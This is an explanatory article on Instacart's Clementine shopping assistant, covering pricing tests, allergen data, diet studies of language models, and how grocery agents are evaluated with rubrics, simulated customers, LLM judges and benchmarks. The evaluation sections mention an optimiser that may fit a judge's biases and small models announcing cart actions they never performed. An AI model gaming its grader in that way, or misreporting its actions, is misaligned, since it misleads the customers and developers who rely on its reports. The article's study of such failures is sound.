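None of these studies tested Clementine, and most of the products weren't groceries. The models are also old by now, including GPT-4o, which Buecheler and colleagues used for most of their detailed results. Such biases can affect fewer choices when an assistant relies on a household's past orders, since a customer who always buys the same coffee has already made the choice. The risk is greatest for new recipes and unbranded items, where past orders are least useful.

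### Savings, compared with what?

Instacart advertises that Clementine finds deals and lower-cost alternatives. The customer chooses a store first, so these savings are relative to other products in that store's Instacart listing. The same groceries might still cost less at another store, or in person at the same store.

Retailers generally set their own prices on Instacart, and some charge more there than in the store. If the barbecue's prices included a 10% markup, the $98.15 cart would cost $89.23 in the store. The $8.92 difference is almost as much as the $8.98 saved by switching to frozen patties, so even if Clementine chose well, the customer would pay about as much as the cart with fresh patties would cost in the store.

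Choosing a store with no markup can therefore save more than switching to a cheaper product. Instacart says it has more such retailers than any other third-party marketplace in North America, and that these retailers grow faster and keep more of their customers. In August 2026, Rogers said Grocery Outlet was removing markups nationwide, along with the regional chains Strack & Van Til and Super King Markets. Customers still pay fees and usually tip.

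### The price tests

Until December 2025, two customers could see different prices for the same product in the same store at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) exposed this through live shopping tests that the think tank ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports, a magazine publisher and testing organisation, and the media group More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers. According to Fox Business' *Instacart’s AI pricing experiment drives up costs for some shoppers, study says*, the volunteers joined Zoom calls, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices.

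The main tests covered Safeway and Target stores in three cities and in North Canton, Ohio. The researchers kept 193 submissions after quality checks. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest, according to James's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026). Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* reports that a follow-up test in November found similar patterns at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

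The researchers discarded more than half of the submissions, and the volunteers weren't a random sample of Instacart's customers. The averages are therefore less certain, but simultaneous screenshots of the same item are enough to support the main finding that prices differed. A 7% difference would raise the price of the barbecue cart from $98.15 to $105.02, so the assistant could make the same choices for two customers and stay within the limit for only one of them.

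*Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) reports the study's estimate that the practice could cost a customer $1,200 a year. This estimate is less reliable. A 7% difference adds up to $1,200 only if a household spends about $17,000 a year, or $330 a week, and consistently gets the higher prices. If Instacart reassigned customers at random for each test, much of the difference would even out over a year.

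The tests used technology from Eversight, a pricing company that Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart said that ten retailers were using it and that they controlled their own prices. It described the tests as short and randomised, and denied using personal, demographic or behavioural data to set prices. The researchers found that prices varied but didn't show that personal data caused the variation, so their findings are compatible with Instacart's account. But in a survey by the researchers, 72% of people who had used Instacart in the past year didn't want it to charge people different prices for any reason.

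Instacart's explanation that retailers were in charge doesn't fully fit Target, which told Consumer Reports that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't share prices with it directly. Instacart started from publicly available Target prices, according to Retail Insight Network.

On 22 December 2025, thirteen days after the study came out, Instacart ended the item-price tests for all retailers on its platform. It acknowledged that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. But it still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts on different customers. If one customer gets $2 off a case of soda and another doesn't, they pay different amounts even though the listed price is the same. Clementine looks for promotions, so the cheapest cart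 it can build may still differ between customers.

### Where the inquiries stand

Reuters reported on 17 December 2025 that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing technology. The FTC declined to confirm the investigation but told Consumer Reports it was "disturbed" by what it had read. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing agreements with 14 retailers and brands. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to disclose clearly when they use personal data to affect prices. The attorney general complained that Instacart had hidden its disclosure on a page reachable only through the fine print.

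Senator Ruben Gallego introduced the One Fair Price Act, which would ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices, and the bill went to a Senate committee. In August 2026, the FTC warned businesses that such pricing could violate existing consumer law, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered Instacart, DoorDash, Walmart, Target and five other companies to explain how they set prices. It wants to know whether people pay different amounts because of their personal data or other factors, such as loyalty programme membership. Delivery companies also have to explain how they calculate workers' pay. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to answer, so the first replies are due around 12 December. The FTC issued the orders as part of a market study and doesn't accuse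 any of the companies in them of breaking the law. As James notes, the FTC hasn't said when it will publish its findings.

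## Checking the cart before ordering

Customers can review the products Clementine picks before the order goes to a shopper. Adams wrote in June that customers review every decision before checkout, but Instacart hasn't said that the app makes them look at each item. A customer can add all the ingredients for a recipe with one tap and then pay.

### Adding, ordering and paying

Clementine can add products to the cart, but the customer has to place the order and pay. The customer isn't committed until they place the order, because only then can a shopper accept it and start work. They also agree to pay at that point, but the final amount can still change if a replacement costs more or Instacart refunds a missing item.

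Instacart's terms may allow for an assistant that can also place orders. ConductAtlas' *AI and Agentic Features Liability Disclaimer* records a May 2026 clause that made customers responsible for reviewing what AI features that could place orders do. ConductAtlas has since withheld some of the clauses it had published from these terms, so this one is less certain than the rest.

Customers can still correct a good deal after checkout, according to Instacart's help page on changing orders:

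| Stage | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|
| Before a shopper accepts the order | Cancel for free, reschedule, add or remove items, change quantities and replacement choices |
| After a shopper accepts, before shopping starts | Make the same changes, though cancelling may cost $15 |
| While the shopper is in the store | Add items, approve or refuse replacements, ask for other changes by chat |
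| After the shopper pays at the till | Read the summary of changes |

The cancellation rules come from a separate help page, where Instacart also explains that customers can't switch an order from delivery to pickup. Late additions can't include alcohol, prescriptions or anything over $49.99. If the order contains a custom cake or deli platter scheduled in advance, the customer can't add or edit any items. The rules are somewhat different on grocers' own sites, where customers have to ask support staff to cancel an order once it has a shopper, according to Instacart's *Order changes*.

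So a forgotten onion is easy to fix, while an order from the wrong store usually means cancelling and starting again.

The cart can also change before checkout without the customer editing it. If an item goes out of stock, or the customer switches to a store that doesn't sell it, the app removes it, shows a message and offers similar products. A customer who dismisses the message may order fewer items than they added.

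### Checking 30 items

It makes sense to start with the mistakes that could do the most harm:

1. **Allergens and diet.** The customer opens the product pages and reads the ingredients and warnings. This catches products that break a dietary rule, including ones the assistant has described as suitable.
2. **Quantities.** This catches wrong guesses about the number of people and confusion over pack sizes, such as ten packs of four corn cobs instead of ten cobs.
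3. **Expensive items.** This catches an unnecessarily costly brand or size. In the $107.13 barbecue cart, the patties, soda, coleslaw and bratwurst made up about two-thirds of the bill, so checking four lines out of ten covered most of the money.
4. **Food already at home.** Clementine has past orders but no view of the cupboard. A recipe that needs a spoonful of soy sauce can add a whole bottle to the cart when there is a full one on the shelf.
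5. **Replacement settings.** This prevents an unsuitable product from arriving after the customer has finished checking. For anything that depends on the label, the customer can choose a refund, or pick a specific replacement and read its label too.
6. **The final total and item count.** The total catches fees, tax and a tip that push the order over budget. The count catches items that the app has removed.

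Reading 30 product pages at 15 seconds each would take seven and a half minutes. The speeds that DoorDash claims for its own assistant imply a saving of roughly eight minutes per cart, so a customer who read every label would lose nearly all of that saving. The assistant saves the most time for customers with the least to check, such as people without allergies, who can skip most of the labels.

### Why a "nut-free" suggestion can be wrong

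To suggest nut-free products reliably, Clementine needs to know which products contain nuts, but the format retailers use to send product data to Instacart isn't well suited to recording this. According to Instacart's *Product claims*, the format has a true-or-false field for "gluten free" but none for "nut free". Retailers can list common allergens in a text field that the app doesn't show to customers. Warnings about shared equipment go in a separate free-text field.

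The sample warning in that document lists egg, milk, soy and wheat as contents, then adds that the factory uses the same equipment for peanuts and tree nuts. Software that read only the list of contents would miss the nut warning and classify the product as nut-free. A search for the letters "nut" would catch this warning, but it would also reject butternut squash and accept almonds.

Instacart also gets product information from manufacturers and packaging, so Clementine may have more than the retailer's data. Instacart hasn't said how Clementine treats a product with a blank allergen field, which is as ambiguous as a missing Health Tag.

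Even complete data can go out of date. A manufacturer can add almond flour to a biscuit without changing its name, while the app still shows the old ingredients. Instacart warns that the packaging may contain more or different information than its listing. The assistant's older help page, however, names both product pages and packaging as the most accurate sources. Packaging is the better guide for someone with an allergy, but they can't read it until the bags arrive, so they need to check the ingredients again at home before anyone eats the food.

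Contamination can also introduce allergens that aren't in a product's recipe. *Availability and Purchasing of Gluten-Free Cereal Products in a Polish Population* explains that a naturally gluten-free grain can pick up gluten on a production line that also handles wheat. Sauces, canned soups and broth can contain gluten too. US law requires labels to name major allergens used as ingredients, but manufacturers decide whether to warn about shared equipment, so a product without a warning may still contain traces of an allergen.

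Finally, the shopper may replace a safe product after the customer has checked it. Large orders are often missing something, so many will include a product that wasn't in the cart the customer reviewed. Someone who chose nut-free granola could receive a similar granola with hazelnuts.

### Tests of language models on diets

The language model can also make mistakes even when its data is accurate. In an early test, Niszczota and Rybicka asked ChatGPT for meal plans for people with food allergies. The review *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (2025) reports that ChatGPT usually left out the allergen but included almond milk in nut-free diets. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (2026) reports that the 56 plans were generally acceptable but had errors in portions, calories and allergens. Almond milk is a standard replacement for dairy,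 so a model that has learned which foods usually go with special diets can suggest it without checking whether it fits the diet requested.

*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) tested five chatbots on 58 questions from the public about vegetarian and vegan nutrition. The 290 answers included potentially harmful content from all five chatbots. The differences in safety between them were not statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to trust one over another.

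In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (2026), three reviewers checked chatbots' meal plans for kidney patients, who have to limit certain nutrients. They found no made-up content, but the chatbots often named a dish, such as Spanish flan, without listing its ingredients. This happened in 70% of Claude's plans, 52% of ChatGPT's, 22% of Llama's and 20% of Gemini's. Errors of all kinds were about twice as common when the patient asked for a particular cuisine. Clementine should leave out ingredients less often because it has to turn a recipe into separate products, but the same problem arises when one of those products is itself a mixture, such as a jar of pesto or curry paste.

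The test closest to Clementine's job is in *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* (2026), which asked GPT-4 for products that people with contact dermatitis, an allergic skin reaction, could use safely. About 79% of roughly 225 answers were valid, under 2% were invalid, and 8% didn't answer the request. Asking again raised the valid share to 83%. The test covered skin allergens and used GPT-4, which is now very old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to groceries. The low rate of invalid answers is still encouraging, but a customer with a severe allergy would need it to be far lower than 2%.

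A plan can also avoid every forbidden food and still be unsuitable. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators* (2026) tested diet plans for a hormonal condition, and all six from Gemini 2.5 Flash contained too few calories. Experts rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans highest, but the differences between individual models weren't statistically significant.

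None of these studies tested Clementine. The best current models are much more capable than the ones studied and would probably make the almond milk mistake less often. *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification* (2026) argues that language models have trouble obeying many prohibitions at once, and that a separate program should check their suggestions against fixed rules, which is another reason to filter products with ordinary code. But neither a better model nor a stricter filter can detect an allergen that is missing from the data, so customers with allergies will still need to read the label.

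### Who is responsible for a mistake

In its terms, Instacart does not guarantee its dietary information, accepts no liability for errors in it, and says customers assume all the risk. On the assistant's help page, the company describes the assistant's answers as "for reference only". Instacart also warns that its nutrition scores, which AI produces using a system from Tufts University, may contain mistakes and that customers should double-check anything important.

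Instacart also says it isn't responsible for third-party content, such as other publishers' recipes, and doesn't claim that it is accurate.

Instacart advertises nut-free suggestions for the whole household but refuses responsibility for whether the suggested items contain nuts. If a customer had an allergic reaction, the terms would make it hard to recover the costs. ConductAtlas' *Instacart Terms of Service* records a version from May 2026 that caps total liability at $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater, and excludes damages for physical injuries. US customers generally have to take disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out by email within 30 days of first accepting the terms. Courts in some places may not enforce all of these terms.

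### Recipes nobody should make

In August 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave had a more basic safety problem with its Savey Meal-bot, which used a language model to write recipes from leftovers that customers typed in. When some people typed in cleaning products, the bot produced recipes for those too, including a drink called "aromatic water mix", made with bleach and ammonia, which release toxic gas when combined. Pak'nSave said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately and that it would keep improving its controls.

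Grocery assistants now have more safeguards, but some wouldn't have prevented this. For instance, Anthropic's check that a product comes from the store's catalogue would allow bleach, because supermarkets sell it. The software also has to check that every ingredient is food, or detect dangerous combinations. A publisher's recipe is safer in this respect because a person has presumably cooked it.

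Instacart says Cart Assistant has a "three-tiered content moderation system" to make sure it responds appropriately to whatever customers ask, but doesn't explain the tiers. They could be three safeguards that developers often use: screening the customer's message, instructing the model on what to refuse, and screening the reply before showing it.

Instacart doesn't mention content moderation in its launch announcement for Clementine. Clementine shares Cart Assistant's technology, and Instacart says in its post on Cart Assistant that the assistant is also built into the Marketplace. Clementine therefore probably has the same moderation system as Cart Assistant, but Instacart hasn't confirmed this.

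General moderation would do little for customers with allergies. A satay recipe with peanut butter is harmless to most people, so there is no reason for a general filter to block it. The assistant can only recognise the danger if it applies the household's own rules.

### Do people actually check?

All of this relies on customers looking carefully, and people tend to check less when a machine has already done the work. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

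People also tend to stick with the default. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at a US company participated in a retirement savings plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of those hired in the previous year, who had to sign up. A ready-made cart works similarly, since customers have to remove what they don't want instead of adding what they do.

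Most people know more about groceries than about retirement plans or flight simulators. They know what they eat and what it normally costs, and they find out within days if the assistant got it wrong. They will probably notice a $17 pack of paper plates, but they are much less likely to notice a missing ingredient or a warning about shared equipment, because nothing in the cart draws attention to it. Engadget advised customers to review Clementine's suggestions before checkout, and guessed that its orders are larger than average because paying for everything it recommends is so easy.

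Instacart could help settle this by publishing how often customers change a proposed cart. It hasn't done so, but it should be able to calculate the figure because it already learns from customers' acceptances and rejections. A high acceptance rate wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because customers also accept carts they haven't read.

The assistant could make checking easier by highlighting products the household doesn't regularly buy, along with any assumptions it made about portions. Instacart hasn't said whether Clementine does this. If 24 of the 30 items are regular purchases, the shopper would have six product pages to check, which takes a minute and a half at 15 seconds each. People with allergies would still need to check their usual products, because manufacturers sometimes change their recipes.

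Customers seem to want AI to help with shopping more than they want it to take over. In Instacart's Harris Poll survey, more than two in three Americans were interested in an AI assistant that could help them decide what to make for dinner. The research firm Gartner found that 44% of US consumers were willing to let AI assist with some shopping tasks, as Modern Retail reported. But Gartner's Greg Carlucci said that consumers aren't yet comfortable with AI building a cart and completing the purchase for them. Clementine fits that preference fairly well because it leaves the purchase to the customer. Consumers' discomfort would be a bigger problem for an assistant that ordered the weekly groceries unprompted.

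No named journalist or tester seems to have published a hands-on review of Clementine as of early December 2026. The closest is Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, which tested Instacart's connections to those two outside chatbots. Schwartz found that both got the order right, but that checkout went less well and Instacart's integration still needed some work. In France, Grumiaux (2026), in *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, had ChatGPT fill a supermarket cart for pickup. ChatGPT made no mistakes, but Grumiaux questioned whether delegating the shopping was worth the effort, given the preparation, the permissions it needed and how much of the usage quota it consumed.

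## Testing whether the carts are good

A journalist can discover a clumsy checkout by placing one order, as Schwartz did, but one order can't show whether an assistant gets one cart in ten wrong or one in three. Estimating the error rate requires many carts and a definition of a good cart that different people would apply in the same way.

### Scoring one cart

Suppose a customer asks for "vegetarian tacos for four, plus milk and eggs, under $25". A sensible cart might hold ten units: a box of taco shells, two cans of black beans, a bag of cheese, two avocados, a jar of salsa, a head of lettuce, a carton of milk and a carton of eggs. The assistant includes only one can of beans, leaves out the eggs and adds a bag of tortilla chips. Its cart costs $24.43.

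*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) compares carts using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the units the customer wanted that are in the cart, and precision is the share of the units in the cart that the customer wanted. The table adds other things a customer would care about, with invented results for stock and time.

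| Measure | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Requested items covered (recall) | 8 of 10 wanted units | 80% |
| Unwanted items avoided (precision) | 8 of 9 units in the cart | 89% |
| Constraints respected | Vegetarian, and under $25 | Pass |
| Sensible quantities | Right for 6 of the 7 requested products in the cart | 86% |
| Items available | Shopper finds 7 of 8 products, but no lettuce | 88% |
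| Edits by the customer | Add eggs, add beans, remove chips, change salsa | 4 |
| Delay | 20 seconds for the draft, 60 for the edits | 80 seconds |

The cart passes the budget test only because the eggs are missing. Adding the eggs ($3.79) and the second can ($1.19) and removing the chips ($3.99) brings the total to $25.42, so the customer also has to switch to a cheaper salsa. A tester should check spending limits on carts that cover the whole request, or an assistant could score well by leaving items out.

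The strictest measure is exact-cart success, which requires exactly the right products and quantities, so the taco cart scores zero. This measure works when the customer has one cart in mind, but someone who wants tacos might be just as happy with soft tortillas. For open-ended requests, testers usually write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that many carts could meet.

### Fixed test cases

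A fixed test case puts the assistant in a prepared situation and checks what it does next. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) gives the example of a customer who types "Reorder my usuals". The order-history tool returns the same recorded orders every time, including two gallons of milk and a loaf of wholewheat bread, so the assistant's list should come from those orders. In another case, the customer asks for a vegetarian taco list for two under $60. The checklist requires every item to be a relevant ingredient and the subtotal to be no more than $60.

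Since the order history and stock don't change, a lower score probably means a change to the assistant made it worse. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so developers still have to run each case several times. Because the stock is frozen, the test can't show whether a shopper would find the items in a real store.

Fixed cases cover only the problems that developers think to include. Shazal and Koen find that most companies' tests start with a new conversation, while many failures appear only after a long or contradictory one. They suggest 50 to 100 cases for each type of task, with a negative case for every positive one. If one case rewards the assistant for asking about a nut allergy, another should penalise it for asking a needless question when someone just wants milk. Otherwise, developers may end up with an assistant that asks too many questions.

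### Simulated customers

Conversations are harder to script because the customer's next message depends on what the assistant says. Developers often have a second language model play the customer, with a goal and instructions on how to react. DoorDash typically runs 50 scenarios eight times each.

Simulated customers are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The models tended to give all their details at the start and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake, while people were more likely to push back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared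 with other people scored 92.7.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Simulated customers sometimes help the assistant in ways that the score doesn't show. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks, which removes a step that the task was supposed to test. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde saw simulated customers supply a product's exact name after the assistant failed to find it, whereas a real customer who wrote "the good bread" might give up.

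Shazal and Koen advise developers to use simulated customers to discover problems, then turn each problem into a fixed test case. DoorDash relies more on simulated customers, but it keeps the surrounding data fixed so that less can vary between runs. DoorDash's approach is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same assistant, because an overly helpful simulated customer usually helps both. The comparison is less reliable when the versions differ in how they ask questions. For example, an assistant that never asks about allergies can do well if the simulated customer always mentions them.

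### Language models as judges

Marking these conversations by hand is slow, so developers give a language model the rubric, the conversation and a record of the assistant's tool calls, and have it decide whether each criterion was met. Xu and colleagues give the model only the evidence relevant to each criterion, because full records contain a lot of text that has nothing to do with quality.

A judge can misread a rule or be stricter than people are. Developers calibrate it as follows:

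1. People mark a set of conversations using the rubric.
2. The judge marks the same conversations.
3. Developers study the disagreements and revise the judge's instructions, or the rubric if its wording is unclear.
4. They test the revised judge on other conversations that people have marked.

They have to repeat this when the assistant gains new features. Even a calibrated judge makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that a meaningful share of the failures flagged at DoorDash came from faults in the testing system, such as a judge's false alarm or a missing record.

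### The ICLR grocery study

The most detailed published test of a grocery assistant comes from Alejandro Breen Herrera and Aayush Sheth of Metis, Steven Xu of DoorDash, and their colleagues, who presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They studied MAGIC (Multi-Agent Grocery Intelligent Concierge), an assistant in which an orchestrator assigns work to several specialised agents.

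Their rubric has 100 points. Failing any check marked with an asterisk fails the whole conversation.

| Area | Points | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 50 | Complete cart* (15), overall success* (15), suitable type of store (8), quantities (6), no extras or duplicates (6) |
| Personalisation | 20 | Use of earlier context (8), preferred store (4), diet (4), preferred brands (4) |
| Safety and compliance | 20 | No unsafe, inaccurate or policy-breaking advice (20) |
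| Conversation | 10 | Accurate claims* (4), flow (3), clarifying questions (2), tone (1) |

The taco cart would fail outright because the customer asked for eggs and didn't get them. A missing topping would be fine, since the judge's instructions treat tacos as complete if the cart has the core ingredients.

The weights are questionable for customers with dietary restrictions. A cart loses 4 points for missing a dietary preference but 6 for including an unwanted bag of chips. An allergen should also fail the safety check, but that check isn't marked as critical either. The rubric also leaves out the delay, the number of edits and whether a shopper found the products.

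To calibrate the judge, Herrera and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The revised instructions were more specific. For instance, the judge had to count only products that the assistant had selected, and to treat a whole cake and a slice as different things.

Agreement between the judge and people rose from 84.1% to 91.4%. These figures match the unweighted averages for shopping, personalisation and conversation. Agreement on safety was 100% before and after. Including safety and applying the rubric's weights gives a rise from 88.5% to 93.5%. Agreement was still lowest on personalisation, at 80.2%.

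A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be too lenient. If 100 out of 1,000 checks deserve a fail, a judge with 91% agreement could pass as many as 90 of those 100. The study gives only overall agreement, so readers can't tell how many bad results the judge catches or how many good ones it rejects.

### Improving all the prompts together

Herrera and colleagues then used the judge to improve the assistant. They first used GEPA to optimise each agent's prompt separately, with a short checklist for that agent's job. This improved every agent except the one that searches for customers' preferences, which seems to have become too closely fitted to its training examples. But optimising the prompts separately couldn't fix problems between agents. If the orchestrator looked up a customer's favourite brand and didn't pass it on, a better prompt for the agent choosing products wouldn't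 help.

In their second method, MAMUT (Multi-Agent Multi-Turn) GEPA, the judge finds failures in recorded conversations, and the optimiser proposes changes to several prompts at once. A simulator reruns the conversations with the new prompts, and the judge scores the results. The program keeps the changes only if they raise the score on separate conversations without reducing safety.

The simulator replays the customer's actual reply when the changed assistant does essentially what the original did. Otherwise, a language model writes a new reply that fits what the customer wanted. This should be more realistic than inventing the whole conversation, though the model has to invent more of it as the assistant's behaviour moves further from the original's.

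Herrera and colleagues compared the two methods on 238 conversations that they had kept out of the optimisation:

| Area | Prompts optimised separately | Prompts optimised together |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| Personalisation | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| Conversation | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety and compliance | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| **Overall** | **77.1%** | **84.7%** |

GEPA had already improved the version that scored 77.1%, so the 7.6-point gain comes from optimising the prompts together rather than separately. The overall scores equal the weighted averages of the four areas, so 84.7% is the share of available points earned, not the share of carts that were ready to order. Even the better version failed the safety and compliance check in about one conversation in eight, although the check covers minor breaches of company policy as well as dangerous advice.

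The main weakness is that the same judge guided the optimisation and scored the final test. The optimiser may have learned to fit the judge's particular biases, and testing on new conversations wouldn't reveal this if the same judge scores them. Having people compare carts from both versions without knowing which was which would be a better test, but the study doesn't report one.

The result is still useful for understanding assistants that divide work among agents, because the biggest gains came where agents have to share information and follow the same rules. It's weaker evidence about Clementine, since Instacart hasn't said whether Clementine divides work this way.

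### What DoorDash and Uber report

DoorDash used to depend on feedback from employees, which averaged about one report a day. It now grades 2,000 conversations a day automatically, according to Xu and colleagues. Before the nationwide launch of Ask DoorDash, this testing helped developers raise quality scores by eight points and cut error rates nearly in half. DoorDash didn't publish the scores, but if the error rate is the share of points the assistant failed to earn, quality rose from roughly 83% to 91%.

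DoorDash also cut the time for a full regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, from more than six hours to about 20 minutes. Both figures are for producing 400 test conversations, which would take a developer about a minute each to type by hand. Faster testing lets DoorDash test more changes, but it doesn't show that the tests are more accurate.

One of those changes was a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores fell sharply at first, partly because Flash sometimes sent search queries in a format that the search tool didn't accept. After engineers fixed such problems, quality matched the old model's within the tests' noise. Model comparisons can therefore be unfair if developers have spent months adapting the prompts and tools to one of the models.

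DoorDash also has some evidence from a seven-day evaluation with real customers. Giving its assistant a memory of customers' habits raised grocery checkout conversion by about 24% and cut the number of turns in a conversation by 7%, according to InfoQ. Checkout conversion doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it doesn't show that a cart is good, since customers can check out with bad ones.

Uber tests its assistant in two layers, according to Biyani and colleagues. Ordinary code first checks objective requirements, such as whether the cart contains the expected items and quantities. A language model that can read images, calibrated with human input, then judges the overall experience, search terms, constraints and written replies. The test requests include invented ones and anonymised difficult cases from real use.

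When Uber's engineers change something, they run the old and new versions on these requests and trace any drop in quality to a particular step. They may fix the drop or accept it because something else improved. Sometimes they find that the judge was wrong. Uber hasn't published any scores, so this work doesn't show whether its carts are better than DoorDash's.

### Public shopping benchmarks

Benchmarks give different models the same tasks, so outsiders can compare the results. *ComboShoppingBench*, by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, and the tests by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde require models to build whole baskets. *EComAgentBench* (2026) hides some of the customer's preferences, and *RealWorldShop* (2026) includes customers who change their requirements during the conversation. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) covers everyday tasks, including shopping and food, while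 *ShoppingComp* (2025) tests product choice and awareness of safety risks.

| Benchmark | Best reported result | Typical errors | Resemblance to a weekly grocery order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComboShoppingBench* | 61.2% of tasks fully correct (GPT-5.5) | Products that don't work together, wrong quantities, poor coupon choices | Fairly close, but few tasks resemble a supermarket order |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | 57% of general shopping carts exactly right (best of eight small open models) | Unwanted extras, poor searches, too little action | Fairly close, but prices and stock never change |
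| *EComAgentBench* | 57.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Failing to gather the evidence needed | Tests hidden preferences, but not whole baskets |
| *RealWorldShop* | General models averaged 1.08 for single replies and 0.80 for sessions | Losing track of changed requirements | Tests changes of mind, but not a household's routine order |
| *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* | 56.1% overall (GPT-5), and under 50% on shopping | Invented prices | Limited, since it grades answers based on web searches |
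| *ShoppingComp* | 17.8% on product choice (GPT-5.2) | Wrong products and missed safety requirements | Limited, since it doesn't test whole baskets |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models across benchmarks. A low score may also reflect strict marking. In *ShoppingComp*, for example, human experts scored only 30.0% on product choice, though they did much better than GPT-5.2 on safety, at 77.1% to 35.4%.

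GPT-5.5 loses credit on *ComboShoppingBench* if it builds a suitable basket but misreports a price or misses the best coupon. It chose suitable products in 83.8% of tasks. Turning off extended reasoning lowered its overall success rate from 61.2% to 14.4%, largely because it then found the best coupons only 39.2% of the time. The difference would be smaller for someone buying groceries without coupons.

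*ComboShoppingBench* also explains why long orders are hard. The tested models failed only about 5% to 7% of individual requirements, but small failure rates add up over a long list, as they do with out-of-stock items. A weekly order with 30 products, a budget and a dietary rule has more requirements than the benchmark's average task, which has about 11.

Small models can also add far too much. In one trial, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde gave the customer a target of 15 products, and the model finished with 28 in the cart, including nine units of a sneaker when the customer wanted one. Recall was 100% because the cart contained everything the customer wanted, but precision was only 34%. Across the eight models, 5% to 16% of announced cart actions had no matching tool call.

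In *EComAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 met 80.6% of the requirements stated in the request, 72.8% of those in the customer's profile and 68.6% of those it had to learn by asking. An assistant may therefore follow "gluten-free" when the customer types it but miss the same preference in a saved profile.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 point to similar problems. In *CARTBench* (2026), which tests shopping advice, all ten models were better at serving the customer's general goal than at following specific requirements. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 169 personal tasks, using people's real ChatGPT conversations as background. Wrong information or recommendations remained a common failure from GPT-5.2 through GPT-6 Astra, and models often missed key details in the conversations.

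Most of the other benchmarks tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current scores are probably higher. None of the benchmarks combines a household's order history with a real store's changing stock and a 30-item order. Herrera and colleagues plan a public benchmark for grocery shopping, which would help fill this gap.

### What Instacart has published

Instacart hasn't published test results for Clementine. At launch, it said the assistant could help customers build a personalised cart "in seconds", Digital Commerce 360 reported. That could mean 5 seconds for a short list or 50 for a week of meals, and it doesn't include the time customers spend correcting the cart.

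Instacart has described how it tests another product, its customer-support chatbot. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes LACE, a system that marks conversations against yes-or-no criteria. These cover whether the chatbot understood the question, answered correctly and efficiently, satisfied the customer and followed the rules.

In the version that worked best, one language model criticises the chatbot from the customer's point of view, and a second defends it. A third reads the conversation and both arguments, then decides. Instacart compared the third model's decisions with people's ratings and repeatedly revised the criteria and prompts.

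Wu reports that the judge had near-perfect accuracy on professionalism and over 90% on criteria that require knowledge of Instacart. For example, a customer may write that the shopper told them their card was declined, then mention that they pay with a digital wallet. Evaluating the reply requires knowing that shoppers pay with a company card, not the customer's, so advice about the wallet would be irrelevant. Conciseness was the hardest criterion to judge because people disagree about it and the models were often stricter than people.

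Instacart could adapt LACE for Clementine by adding checks on products, quantities, prices and diets, but hasn't said whether it has. LACE's accuracy figures for support conversations don't apply to grocery carts, because what makes each one good is too different.

### A fair outside test

An outside tester could compare Clementine with Ask DoorDash and Uber Eats Cart Assistant by checking only the final carts for missing and unwanted products. To find out why an item is missing, the tester would need the company's records of the assistant's tool calls, because the assistant may have searched badly or never searched.

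The tester would need to send the same requests to all three services at about the same time, using a branch that all three cover. Otherwise, differences in stock or prices could look like differences between the assistants. The requests should include photographed lists, recipes, budgets and dietary rules, and the tester should write the rubric before seeing any carts. People who don't know which service produced each cart should do at least some of the marking.

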